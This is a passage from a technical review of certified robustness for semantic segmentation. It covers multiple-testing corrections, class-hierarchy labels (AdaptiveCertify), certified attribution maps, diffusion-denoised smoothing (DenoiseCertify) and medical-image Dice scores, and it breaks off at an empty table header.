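The measured differences are accordingly small. Fischer and colleagues reran their image experiments with Bonferroni instead of Holm. On Cityscapes at a single scale, abstentions rose by at most 0.31 percentage points and accuracy fell by at most 0.21. When the network combined its predictions at several scales, abstentions rose by 1.7 points and accuracy fell by 1.25. On Pascal Context every difference was below 0.01 points, and on point clouds abstentions rose by 0.03 to 0.32 points. In one Cityscapes setting Bonferroni abstained slightly less often than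 Holm, which is impossible on the same votes. The two runs presumably drew different noise, so the smallest differences are weak evidence about the effect of the correction. Fischer and colleagues still recommend Holm in most cases because it takes only a tenth of a second per image.

They also compared the two corrections on synthetic data with N components, each right 95% of the time, and α = 0.1. As N increased, both corrections certified a smaller share of the components, but Holm's share fell more slowly. The stated sample of 1,000 copies would not produce this decline if τ was 0.75, as in their other synthetic tests. A component with 950 of 1,000 votes would then have a p-value below 10⁻⁶⁰, which passes at any significance level in the experiment. The decline does appear with 100 copies. Both corrections then certify more than 99% of 100 components, but of a million components Bonferroni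 certifies about 44% and Holm about 62%.

### Tolerating a few errors

Under the family-wise error rate (FWER), a single falsely certified pixel among two million counts as a complete failure. A weaker criterion, the k-FWER, limits the probability of k or more false certifications. Allowing b false certifications corresponds to k = b + 1, and k = 1 is the ordinary FWER.

Lehmann and Romano show that testing every hypothesis at level kα/N is enough. The expected number of false rejections is then at most kα, so by Markov's inequality the chance of k or more is at most α. Their stepwise version, which generalises Holm's, uses the level kα/N for the k smallest p-values and kα/(N + k − i) for the i-th smallest after that. Both procedures are valid under any dependence between the p-values. Lehmann and Romano also prove that raising the stepwise levels from the k-th onward requires an assumption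 about dependence.

Unlike Holm, this criterion lowers the minimum number of copies because it also raises the first level. The figures below are for a Cityscapes image and α = 0.001.

| False pixels allowed | Copies needed, τ = 0.75 | Copies needed, τ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 75 | 419 |
| 1 | 73 | 405 |
| 0.1% (2,097) | 49 | 270 |
| 1% (20,971) | 41 | 225 |

Fischer and colleagues tested the criterion on synthetic data and report a huge gain from allowing a single error among a million components. The table suggests a tiny gain, since one allowed error only doubles the level. Both can be true, again because votes are whole numbers. With 100 copies, α = 0.001, τ = 0.75 and components that are right 95% of the time, Holm's method requires 98 votes and certifies about 12% of a million components. Doubling the levels is just enough to lower the requirement to 97 votes, which raises the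 share to about 26%. At another α or N, doubling the level might not certify any more components.

Allowances of 0.1% or 1% also helped greatly in those tests, but they are harder to accept on an image because the guarantee neither identifies the false pixels nor prevents them from clustering. Errors may well cluster, since neighbouring pixels share their noise, and the 2,097 pixels allowed at 0.1% would cover an object of about 46 by 46 pixels, such as a distant pedestrian. The allowance must also be subtracted from any certified accuracy computed this way for it to remain a lower bound.

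A further relaxation controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of errors among the certified pixels. Fischer and colleagues mention it but don't test it, because they say it replaces certified robustness with a looser, probabilistic claim. Lehmann and Romano offer intermediate procedures that bound the probability that the share of errors exceeds a chosen limit. A user could then state with 99.9% confidence that at most 1% of the certified pixels in a given image are errors. One of these procedures needs no assumption about dependence between the tests, but it requires stricter significance levels. No published segmentation certificate seems to use either approach.

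### One threshold or a bound for every output

Instead of using a common threshold, one can compute a lower confidence bound on each output's top-class probability and derive a separate radius for each output. All N bounds must then hold at once. Fischer and colleagues argue that a fixed threshold suits multiple testing better. A pixel with an overwhelming vote has a p-value far below its level, and once it passes, Holm's procedure can test weaker pixels at looser levels. A confidence bound has no such slack, because it is always set to the largest probability that its error allowance permits.

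The argument is correct but makes little practical difference. A Clopper–Pearson bound at level α/N exceeds τ exactly when the Bonferroni test against τ rejects. Bounds at α/N therefore certify the same pixels as SegCertify with Bonferroni, and they do so for every τ at once, from one set of votes. SegCertify users must fix τ before sampling, and to try several values on the same votes they would have to divide α among them. The only disadvantage of separate bounds is that they miss the small improvement Holm's correction gives over Bonferroni.

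Collective certificates need a separate bound for each output, because they take into account how robust each one is. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) explains in an appendix that its basic method is the Bonferroni correction, which certifies each of the D outputs at level α/D. This is valid for every kind of bound in the paper, including bounds on the mean and variance of a model's scores, which don't come from a single vote count. The method smooths groups of outputs with different noise, so each group also needs its own noisy copies of the input.

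For certificates that depend only on the top-class probability, Schuchardt and colleagues propose a sharper version in their appendix, modelled on Holm's method. They sort the outputs by votes and compute Clopper–Pearson bounds at level α/D for the output with the most votes, α/(D − 1) for the next, and so on up to α for the last. They treat each bound as a threshold that its output just passes, and conclude from this that all D bounds hold jointly with probability 1 − α.

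This conclusion is wrong. Holm's proof covers hypotheses chosen before sampling, whereas here the votes determine each threshold, and by construction the procedure never has to stop. Two outputs with top-class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.6, 1,000 copies and α = 0.05 give a counterexample. The first output almost always gets more votes, so its bound has an error rate of up to 0.025, and the other's is up to 0.05. If the votes are independent, the chance that at least one bound is too high can approach 7.4%. Holm's levels grow because a certified pixel leaves the list of possible errors, but a confidence bound can always be too high, so no output leaves that list.

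For a Cityscapes image, the levels α/D, …, α add up to about 15α. The mistake also undermines the appendix's claim that separate bounds always match or beat SegCertify with Holm, since valid bounds at α/D can miss the few extra pixels that Holm certifies. Using α/D for every output fixes the mistake, and with hundreds of copies or more it changes the radii only slightly.

### Cheaper sampling

Most recent work on how many samples certification needs considers a single label per input. In *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, Voráček (2024) attributes part of the wasted sampling to the Clopper–Pearson bound. A sample of n votes has only n + 1 possible outcomes, so the bound's error rate is usually lower than the rate α that the user allowed. Voráček's version uses a random number between 0 and 1 to interpolate between neighbouring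 outcomes. Its error rate is exactly α, and he proves that no other interval does better.

For a unanimous vote, the p-value becomes W·τⁿ instead of τⁿ. On a Cityscapes image with 300 copies, about 27% of the unanimous pixels would then pass at τ = 0.935, where the standard test certifies nothing, and about 6% would pass at τ = 0.94. The share of certified pixels therefore falls steeply as τ rises instead of dropping to zero all at once, but chance decides which of several equally stable pixels get a certificate. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also aims for intervals with an exact error rate, by grouping the classes.

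Voráček's other proposal lets the sample size vary. With an ordinary interval, someone who draws 100,000 copies may find that ten would have been enough, and someone who needs more than 100,000 cannot draw them, because the first test has already used up α. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every copy, and all of these intervals hold jointly with probability 1 − α, so sampling can stop at any time. One construction updates the interval only when the number of copies reaches a power of two, 2ᵏ, and allows an error probability of α/(k(k + 1)) at each update, which adds up to α over all k ≥ 1.

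Segmentation would benefit less. Each run of the network labels all pixels, so sampling can't stop for stable pixels while it continues for others, and the borderline pixels would determine the number of runs unless the procedure abstained on them early. The sequence also raises the minimum number of copies. With the power-of-two schedule, a Cityscapes pixel could pass τ = 0.75 no earlier than at 128 copies, compared with 75 for a sample size fixed in advance.

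*Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies confidence sequences to the margin between the top two class scores. *RRISE* (2026), which estimates radii with a surrogate, lists other ways to use fewer noisy copies, such as sampling fewer for easy inputs and reusing results across related classifiers.

The largest reductions in computation come from weakening the guarantee. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace the certificate with a test that approves an input if the model's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a cutoff. They run the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled inputs and choose the lowest cutoff at which the test's rate of approving inputs that the certificate rejects stays within a small tolerance. They adjust this tolerance so that the result also holds for perturbed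 inputs. The probability that an attack flips a future input's label and the test still approves the input is then at most α, on average over inputs.

On ImageNet photographs at radius 0.14, with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, ordinary smoothing needed 2,000 runs of the network per image and certified 70.1% of the images. The stand-in needed 51 runs, 50 of them to find the label, and approved 56.1%, with a measured false-approval rate of 2.3%. The gap grows with the radius, and at 0.5 the stand-in approved 29.0% of the images while ordinary smoothing certified 54.7%. Zargarbashi and colleagues list no result for the stand-in at 0.75, though they reached that radius when they used the calibration data more heavily and a different network.

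The error rate is the share of all inputs that are falsely approved, so if 56% of inputs are approved, a 5% limit allows up to 9% of the approvals to be false. Zargarbashi and colleagues also note that the rate can exceed α within rare classes, and that the guarantee assumes future clean inputs resemble the calibration data. Nobody seems to have tried the method on segmentation. Its proof treats each input as either falsely approved or not, so a version that limits the share of falsely approved pixels would need a further argument.

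## Changing the label set: class hierarchies and attribution maps

Extra noisy copies help a pixel whose top-class probability is slightly above the threshold τ, but not one that the base classifier labels car in 58% of the copies and truck in 41%, because neither class comes near a threshold of 0.75. The two classes together account for 99% of the copies, so the label "vehicle" could pass where "car" fails. In 2024, Anani and colleagues used this idea in AdaptiveCertify, a version of SegCertify that can return coarser labels. A year later, the same researchers reduced the label set to two, important and unimportant, to certify maps that explain a classifier's decisions.

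### Which classes the votes split between

On 40 images from each of four datasets, Anani and colleagues counted the sets of classes that the base classifier alternated between at unstable pixels. Many of the most frequent sets have an obvious common name. For example, one set consists of dirt, grass, gravel, sand and other ground, and another of floor and ground. Other frequent sets have no such obvious name, such as building and person on Cityscapes, which the class hierarchy groups only under the broad class of obstacle.

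### How AdaptiveCertify works

The method needs a class hierarchy, a tree whose level 0 holds the classes of the base classifier. In the four-level hierarchy for Cityscapes, bus belongs to vehicle at level 1 and to dynamic obstacle at level 2. Some classes, such as road, have no parent, and for them AdaptiveCertify works exactly like SegCertify. The procedure has five steps:

1. The base classifier processes n₀ = 10 noisy copies and gives every class a score between 0 and 1 at each pixel. The procedure averages the scores over the copies.
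2. The gap between the two highest averages sets the pixel's level. A wide gap keeps the pixel at level 0, and a narrow one moves it to a coarser level.
3. The class with the highest average, or its ancestor at the chosen level, becomes the guess.
4. The base classifier labels n fresh copies. The procedure converts each label to its ancestor at the pixel's level and counts the votes for the guess.
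5. A binomial test compares the count with τ, as in SegCertify. The pixel keeps its label if the p-value is at most α/N, and otherwise receives ⊘.

All certified pixels share the radius σΦ⁻¹(τ), as before. Unlike SegCertify, the method needs the base classifier's scores as well as its labels. The gap thresholds on Cityscapes are 0, 0 and 0.25, which most likely means that a pixel keeps its fine label if its gap is above 0.25 and moves to level 1 if it is smaller. The formula Anani and colleagues print for this rule would always select the coarsest level if taken literally, but their description matches step 2.

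Suppose the pixel from the start of this section is in a Cityscapes image, with σ = 0.25, τ = 0.75, α = 0.001 and n = 100, and its average scores in the first round are 0.52 for car and 0.41 for truck. The gap is 0.11, so the pixel moves to level 1 and the guess becomes vehicle. In the second round car gets 58 votes, truck 41 and road 1. A pixel needs 98 votes to pass the Bonferroni-corrected test. SegCertify would test car, count 58 votes and abstain. AdaptiveCertify counts 99 votes for vehicle, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹ against a level of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. It therefore certifies vehicle at radius 0.17.

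### Why choosing the level does not spoil the test

Like SegCertify, AdaptiveCertify uses separate copies for guessing and for testing. It chooses each pixel's level and guess using only the first 10 copies, so each pixel has a single hypothesis fixed before testing, and the Bonferroni correction applies unchanged.

Using separate copies to choose the level is safe but not necessary. Because every vote for car is also a vote for vehicle and for dynamic obstacle, a procedure could take only the guessed class from the first copies and then return the finest label, from car upwards, that reaches 98 votes. Suppose vehicle is the broadest of these labels whose true probability is τ or less. Certifying car or vehicle would then be an error. Vehicle reaches 98 votes with probability at most α/N, and car can reach 98 only if vehicle does too, so one test's error allowance covers all levels.

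This rule would need no gap thresholds and would avoid a loss of detail that can occur with AdaptiveCertify. If a network gives car a score of 0.55 and truck 0.40 in every noisy copy, car wins every vote and SegCertify certifies it, but AdaptiveCertify computes a gap of 0.15 and tests only the coarser class, vehicle.

If a pixel is certified as vehicle, it still receives some vehicle class in more than half of the noisy copies after any perturbation within the radius. An attacker may still change the most frequent class from car to truck. The hierarchy level also depends on the input, so AdaptiveCertify may return a finer label, a coarser one or ⊘ on the perturbed image. Apart from sampling errors, it can't return a label that excludes vehicles, such as road.

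### A score that rewards finer labels

Certified accuracy would make coarse labels look better than they are, since a method could put every class into one group and certify nearly everything. Anani and colleagues therefore introduced certified information gain (CIG), in which a correct label counts for less the more classes it covers. With |Y| for the number of classes and G(v) for the number of classes that the label v covers,

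CIG = (1/N) · Σ (1 − ln G(vᵢ) / ln |Y|),

where the sum runs over the pixels whose certified label is the true class or a group that contains it. Wrong labels and abstentions both add 0. If every label is a single class, CIG equals certified accuracy.

On the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a correct fine label counts 1, and the label human, which covers person and rider, counts 0.76. If vehicle covers car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle, it counts 0.39. A group of all 19 classes would count 0. A group of the same size counts more in a larger label set, so a group of six among 171 classes counts 0.65.

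### Results against SegCertify

The tests used 200 full-size images from each of four datasets: Cityscapes, Pascal Context, ACDC and COCO-Stuff-10K. ACDC has traffic scenes in snow, rain, fog and darkness, with the same 19 classes as Cityscapes. COCO-Stuff-10K has everyday photographs and 171 classes. The base classifiers were HRNetV2 networks trained with noise of σ = 0.25. For ACDC, Anani and colleagues reused the network trained on Cityscapes to test the method in unfamiliar conditions. The table gives results for σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, with 100 copies and τ = 0.75 for radius 0.17, and 500 copies and τ = 0.95 for radius 0.41.

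| Dataset | Radius | Abstained, SegCertify | Abstained, AdaptiveCertify | CIG, SegCertify | CIG, AdaptiveCertify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.17 | 7% | 5% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| ACDC | 0.17 | 21% | 16% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Pascal Context | 0.17 | 20% | 16% | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| COCO-Stuff-10K | 0.17 | 20% | 13% | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Cityscapes | 0.41 | 12% | 9% | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| ACDC | 0.41 | 29% | 25% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
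| Pascal Context | 0.41 | 30% | 26% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| COCO-Stuff-10K | 0.41 | 31% | 25% | 0.53 | 0.56 |

SegCertify abstained on 7% of Cityscapes pixels in this test, compared with 11% in Fischer and colleagues' test with the same network and settings, probably because the images differ. More noise widens the gap between the methods. At σ = 0.5 and radius 0.34, SegCertify abstained on 26% of Cityscapes pixels and AdaptiveCertify on 15%, but CIG was low for both, at 0.41 and 0.44 respectively.

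AdaptiveCertify reduces abstentions by much more than it raises CIG. On COCO-Stuff at radius 0.17, it labels seven more pixels in every hundred than SegCertify, but CIG rises by only 0.02, or roughly 0.3 per additional pixel. Many of the new labels must therefore be wrong or cover large groups of classes, unless AdaptiveCertify also gave coarser labels to pixels that SegCertify had certified with fine ones.

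The gains in CIG may also be slightly too high. For each dataset, Anani and colleagues chose the gap thresholds that gave the highest CIG on the first 100 test images, after trying more than 60 settings. The 200 images in the table presumably include those 100, and a gain of 0.01 is small enough for this choice to matter. The direction of the change in abstentions is more certain, because with the same copies and the same guess, a coarser label gets at least as many votes.

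Rare classes lose a far larger share of their pixels to abstention than common ones. On Cityscapes, SegCertify's abstention rate rises from 7% over all pixels to 21% when every class counts equally, and AdaptiveCertify's rises from 5% to 16%.

Anani and colleagues also compared pixels near object boundaries with all others, on the first 100 images of each dataset. On Cityscapes, SegCertify abstained on 19.3% of boundary pixels and 5.1% of the rest, and AdaptiveCertify on 13.7% and 3.7%. These averages imply that boundary pixels made up about 15% of the image and about 40% of SegCertify's abstentions, so most of its abstentions were elsewhere.

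### When a coarse label is useful

A coarse label is useful only if the user can act on it. CIG measures how much a label narrows down the list of classes, which may matter little for a given task. A car's planning software could probably use the label "vehicle", but if that group includes both bicycles and trains, the label gives little information about how the object will move.

Anani and colleagues answer that users can adjust the hierarchy and the thresholds to trade detail against the number of certified pixels, depending on their application. They argue that a self-driving car is better off with a certified statement that an area is drivable or not than with no statement. On Cityscapes and ACDC, they also tested versions that keep every pixel at one fixed level of the hierarchy. Coarser levels generally certified more pixels but had lower CIG. AdaptiveCertify had the highest CIG for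 every number of copies, and certified more pixels than the finest level but fewer than the coarser ones.

This answer works if someone builds the hierarchy around the task. The tested hierarchies mostly group classes by everyday meaning. The Pascal Context hierarchy, for example, puts grass, mountain and sky under nature, although a car can drive on grass but not on sky. Anani and colleagues did not measure whether coarse labels improve any later decision, so the benefit for driving has been argued but not shown.

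### Certifying an attribution map as a two-class mask

An attribution map scores how much each pixel of an image mattered to a classifier's decision. Tiny changes to the image can rearrange the map even though the classifier's label stays the same. Earlier certificates for such maps bound a single number per image, such as the share of the k highest-scoring pixels that stay in the top k under any allowed perturbation. In 2025, Anani and colleagues certified each pixel instead, by turning the map into a segmentation mask:

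1. The attribution method scores every pixel of a noisy copy of the image.
2. The K% of pixels with the highest scores become "important" and the rest "unimportant".
3. SegCertify repeats this over many noisy copies, counts the votes, and labels each pixel important, unimportant or ⊘.

The mask depends only on the ranking of the pixels, so the certificate does not cover the scores themselves. A pixel can also leave the top K% because other pixels overtake it. The classifier's label would need a separate certificate.

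The standard settings were σ = 0.15, τ = 0.75, α = 0.001 and 100 noisy copies, which give a radius of 0.10. The images had 224 by 224 pixels, so under the Bonferroni correction a pixel must fall on the same side of the cut in at least 96 of the 100 copies to be certified. At τ = 0.95 no method certified any pixel, because that threshold requires at least 346 copies even if all of them agree.

### Twelve attribution methods compared

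Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on 100 ImageNet photographs. They used five classifiers: four convolutional networks (ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152 and VGG-11) and one transformer (ViT-B/16). The attribution methods belong to three families:

- Five methods pass information backwards through the network. The simplest, Grad, measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the units of each layer in turn, until it reaches the pixels.
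- Another five, including CAM and Grad-CAM, combine the activations of a late layer into a coarse map.
- The last two hide parts of the image and measure how the output changes. Occlusion slides a patch across the image, and RISE uses 6,000 random masks.

The researchers applied the methods to both the input pixels and the network's final spatial layer. They enlarged the maps from that layer to the size of the image. They did not test LRP or CAM on the transformers. They scored the certified maps in three ways.

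The **share certified** is the percentage of pixels that receive either label. On the input pixels of ResNet-18, RISE certified the most pixels at every radius from 0.10 to 0.22, and LRP came second. The other four backward methods certified almost nothing. Most methods certified more pixels at the final layer than at the input.

A high share of certified pixels can be misleading when K is small. If a method returned random scores, each pixel would be unimportant in 90% of the copies at K = 10, well above τ = 0.75. With 1,000 copies, SegCertify would certify almost the whole meaningless map as unimportant. In the tests, lowering K also moved certified pixels from important to unimportant.

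**Certified localization.** The researchers arranged four images of different classes in a two-by-two grid and measured what share of the pixels certified as important fell in the image of the target class. Chance would give 25%. At K = 10, LRP, RISE and Occlusion were close to 100% on the input pixels, and CAM and Grad-CAM were close to 100% at the final layer. Grad had the best score on the input pixels at radius 0.10, but it certified almost no pixels there. At the final layer it certified many pixels but localized no better than chance, because its maps had nearly the same grid pattern for every image.

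Anani and colleagues state that the share of pixels certified and the localization score stay the same for every perturbation within the radius. Even the published theorem does not imply this, because it covers only pixels that have a label. A pixel with ⊘ on the original image may become important on the perturbed one, and if it lies in the wrong part of the grid, the localization score falls.

The faithfulness test deletes the pixels certified as important, in steps of K = 10, 30 and 50, and tracks the classifier's confidence in the correct class. Confidence should fall quickly if those pixels matter. On the input pixels, LRP and RISE caused the largest falls after the first deletion, and Grad-CAM the smallest. At the final layer, most methods changed the predicted class after the first deletion. Even Grad did, despite its uninformative maps. Anani and colleagues suggest that deleting pixels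 in a grid pattern disrupts the classifier whether or not those pixels matter.

LRP and RISE balanced the three scores best overall, and RISE kept that balance on the transformer, where most other methods did poorly. However, RISE takes a lot of computation. If it applies all 6,000 masks to each of 100 noisy copies, one certified map requires 600,000 runs of the classifier.

In 2026 Anani and others extended stability guarantees to circuits, the parts of a network that account for its behaviour on a given concept. According to the publication list on MPI for Informatics' page *Alaa Anani*, the certified circuits were up to 91% more accurate than those of earlier methods and used 45% fewer neurons.

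## Denoising before segmenting, and the results on medical images

Coarser labels help when noise makes a car look like a truck, but not when it hides the vehicle altogether, and larger radii need more noise. At τ = 0.75 the certified radius is about 0.67σ, so a radius of 0.17 needs σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.67 needs σ = 1.0. On a scale from 0 to 255, σ = 1.0 adds noise with a standard deviation of 255 to each colour value, which is the full range from black to white. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* reports that SegCertify's certified accuracy at this noise level was 6% on Cityscapes and 8% on Pascal Context.

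### Two remedies

One remedy is to train the network on noisy images, as Fischer and colleagues did. The network must then learn both to ignore noise and to label pixels, and a different radius may require training another network.

*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) left the classifier unchanged and placed a denoiser in front of it. The denoiser, a second network, removes the Gaussian noise from each copy before the classifier labels it. It worked better when it was trained to preserve the classifier's label for the clean image as well as to restore the image.

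On ImageNet, an ordinary classifier had a certified accuracy of 4% at radius 0.5 without a denoiser and 33% with one, compared with 52% for a classifier trained on noise. Salman and colleagues also had to train a separate denoiser for each noise level.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model. Diffusion models learn to generate images by estimating and removing noise that has been added to real ones. Their training covers noise levels from almost none to pure noise, so one model works for every σ.

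With this denoiser and an unmodified classifier, certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 rose to 71%, 14 percentage points above the previous best. The advantage shrank as the radius grew, and at radius 3.0 the method was worse than the best classifiers trained on noise.

### DenoiseCertify step by step

DenoiseCertify, the method in *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models*, combines this denoiser with SegCertify. The main technical step is to match two descriptions of noise. Smoothing adds noise to the image and leaves the image itself at full strength, which gives x + σε. A diffusion model expects an image that fades as the noise grows,

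x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε,

where t is the timestep and a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t increases. Multiplying x + σε by √a_t gives exactly this form if

σ² = (1 − a_t)/a_t.

For σ = 0.5 the equation gives a_t = 0.8. The procedure is then as follows:

1. It finds the timestep whose a_t satisfies the equation for the chosen σ.
2. It adds Gaussian noise to the original image and multiplies the result by √a_t, which is about 0.89 for σ = 0.5.
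3. The diffusion model estimates the clean image in a single step.
4. The segmentation network labels every pixel of the denoised image.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for all the copies, the procedure counts votes, tests them against τ and corrects for multiple tests, exactly as SegCertify does.

The paper's text gives a different rescaling formula, which multiplies the noise by 1 − a_t, but its algorithm listing has the correct version.

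Image generators normally remove noise over many steps. Carlini and colleagues argue that one step is better here, because the first estimate already uses all the information in the noisy image, and each further step adds new noise and leaves the model to invent the missing detail. One step also worked better for segmentation, where gradual denoising lowered certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 from 0.65 to 0.52 on Cityscapes and from 0.54 to 0.46 on Pascal Context. In one example image, it erased a flower pot and a person reading. At σ = 1.0, gradual denoising also needs 258 runs of the diffusion model for each noisy copy instead of one.

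### Why the proof is unaffected

Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the denoiser D and the segmentation network S can form a single base classifier, f(x + ε) = S(D(x + ε)). The guarantee applies to the smoothed version of this combination. As Salman and colleagues point out, the original network does not become robust on its own.

The denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise, and the proof doesn't require it to remove the attacker's perturbation. If it erases a pedestrian from many of the copies, the affected pixels may receive ⊘ or even a certified wrong label, but the radius is still valid. The gap in SegCertify's published theorem applies here too, so an attacker within the radius may turn a certified pixel into ⊘.

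The proof requires the denoiser to work from the noisy copy alone. If the denoiser also used the original input, the attacker's perturbation could reach the output without passing through the noise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) describes a denoiser that is guided by the input over many steps. Its certificate needs a different proof, which treats the steps as a sequence of noisy mechanisms and adds up their effects with tools from differential privacy. The evaluation used ImageNet classification, not segmentation.

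### Results on street scenes and photographs

The DenoiseCertify experiments used the same 100 images from each dataset as Fischer and colleagues, with 100 noisy copies of each image, τ = 0.75 and α = 0.001. The denoiser has 552 million parameters and was trained on ImageNet photographs. The segmentation model, a transformer called ViT-Adapter with about 570 million parameters, was not trained on noise. The table compares this combination with SegCertify, which used the HRNetV2 network that Fischer and colleagues trained at σ = 0.25.

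| Dataset | Radius | Accuracy, SegCertify | Accuracy, DenoiseCertify | mIoU, SegCertify | mIoU, DenoiseCertify | Abstained, SegCertify | Abstained, DenoiseCertify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 11% | 24% |
| Cityscapes | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 40% | 36% |
| Cityscapes | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 31% | 53% |
| Pascal Context | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 22% | 28% |
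| Pascal Context | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 41% | 40% |
| Pascal Context | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 13% | 62% |

The paper reports mean gains of 21 points in accuracy and 14 in mIoU, which match the averages over these six rows. The averages include Cityscapes at radius 0.17, where DenoiseCertify is 11 points less accurate.

The two methods also fail differently. At radius 0.67 on Cityscapes, SegCertify labels 6% of the pixels correctly and abstains on 31%, so it certifies a wrong label for most of the rest. DenoiseCertify abstains on about half the pixels, and nearly all the labels it returns are correct. This is an advantage for a user who can pass unlabelled areas to a person.

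### How much of the gain comes from the denoiser

Part of the gain comes from the newer segmentation network. With the denoiser in front of the same noise-trained HRNetV2 that SegCertify used, the mean gain over the six rows was only about 9.5 points of accuracy and 1 point of mIoU.

The denoiser helps most when nobody can retrain the segmentation network. On Cityscapes images at quarter scale, SegCertify had an accuracy of 0.34 at radius 0.17 with an HRNetV2 trained only on clean images. Adding the denoiser raised the accuracy to 0.78.

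At the larger radii, SegCertify's network was tested on two or four times the noise it was trained on. Shrinking the noisy image reduces this mismatch. On half-scale Cityscapes images at radius 0.34, SegCertify reaches an accuracy of 0.86 and an mIoU of 0.54, well above DenoiseCertify's best figures of 0.68 and 0.29, so the older method of shrinking the image worked better than denoising on this dataset.

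The DenoiseCertify radii may also need to be halved. Diffusion models take colour values between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1, so Carlini and colleagues halve their radii to make them comparable with earlier work. DenoiseCertify does not halve its radii, although the 258 steps it reports for σ = 1.0 match noise of 1.0 on the wider scale. Noise of 1.0 on the usual scale corresponds to about step 396 of the standard schedule.

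If the researchers added the noise on the wider scale, each DenoiseCertify radius in the table should be half as large. The 0.54 accuracy on Pascal Context would then be for radius 0.17, where SegCertify reached 0.55. If they added it on the usual scale, the radii are correct, but the timestep didn't match the noise, which probably lowered the scores.

### Resolution, distortion and running time

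The diffusion model accepts only images of 256 by 256 pixels, so DenoiseCertify shrinks each noisy Cityscapes image to this size, which leaves one pixel for every 32, and then enlarges the denoised result. With the clean HRNetV2, accuracy at σ = 0.25 was 0.58 when the network processed full-size images, 0.74 at half scale and 0.78 at quarter scale. The researchers attribute this to quarter scale being closest to the denoiser's output size, so the enlargement does less damage. If shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, it also weakens the noise, and the timestep computed for σ then assumes more noise than is left.

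Denoising also changes the images that the segmentation network receives. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show that the one-step estimate equals

x + σ(ε − ε̂),

where ε̂ is the denoiser's estimate of the noise. Any error in that estimate therefore reaches the image multiplied by σ. On 3,000 small photographs, the distance between clean and denoised images grew steadily with σ. Their remedy is to search for noise that makes the denoised image hard to classify and to train the classifier on the results. This improved certified accuracy on three classification benchmarks, but it gives up the advantage of an unchanged model. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) also retrains the classifier, after filtering out denoised images that no longer show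 the original object.

In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) measured how much denoising lowers segmentation accuracy on clean images, but did not certify any predictions. They cropped photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, so the images needed little resizing. With DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, adding heavy noise (timestep 396, which corresponds to σ = 1.0 on the usual scale) and then denoising in one step lowered the mIoU from 79.3 to 61.3. Very light noise (timestep 10) lowered it only to 79.0, but could certify only a tiny radius. These drops were measured on single denoised images, before any vote or statistical test.

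DenoiseCertify moderately increases running time, from 93 to 131 seconds per full-size Cityscapes image with HRNetV2. Presumably, almost all the extra time goes to running the diffusion model 110 times, at about a third of a second per run.

### Certified Dice and the abstained pixels

Much the same team applied the method to medical images. Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, describe their work as the first on certified segmentation in this field. Their main score is the Dice score. For a predicted region P and a reference region G, which a human expert has usually drawn, it is

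Dice = 2|P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|).

The Dice score equals 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the regions don't overlap. Like the IoU, it leaves out the background that both masks agree on, which matters in scans where a lesion may fill only a small part of the image.

Laousy and colleagues compute a certified Dice score by applying the formula to the certified mask, "ignoring the abstain class", which most naturally means leaving out pixels marked ⊘. This choice can make a large difference. Suppose that a lesion covers 1,000 pixels, and the procedure certifies 800 of them correctly but abstains on the other 200 and on 200 more just outside the edge.

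| Treatment of the abstained pixels | Dice |
|---|---|
| They drop out of both masks | 1.00 |
| They count as background in the prediction | 0.89 |
| They all count as errors | 0.80 |

Only the last figure is a lower bound on the majority vote's Dice score under every perturbation within the radius. In the study, a network trained on noise had a Dice score of 0.91 for lungs without smoothing and a certified Dice score of 0.96 with it. Majority voting may account for part of the rise, but dropping the least certain pixels would also raise the score.

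### Results on X-rays, skin lesions and colonoscopies

The study covers five public datasets. Three contain chest X-rays: JSRT, with 247 images and masks for lungs, heart and collarbones, and the Montgomery and Shenzhen sets, with 138 and 662 images and masks for the lungs alone. The fourth has 2,694 photographs of skin lesions, and the fifth, CVC-ClinicDB, has 612 colonoscopy images. A fifth of each dataset is used for testing, which is only about 50 images for JSRT and 28 for Montgomery.

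They trained two versions of each of three segmentation networks, one with noise of σ = 0.25 for SegCertify and one without noise for the denoising method. The denoiser, the number of copies and the threshold were the same as for DenoiseCertify. The table gives certified Dice scores for ResUNet++, which had the best results overall.

| Target | Radius 0.17, SegCertify | Radius 0.17, with denoiser | Radius 0.67, SegCertify | Radius 0.67, with denoiser |
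|---|---|---|---|---|
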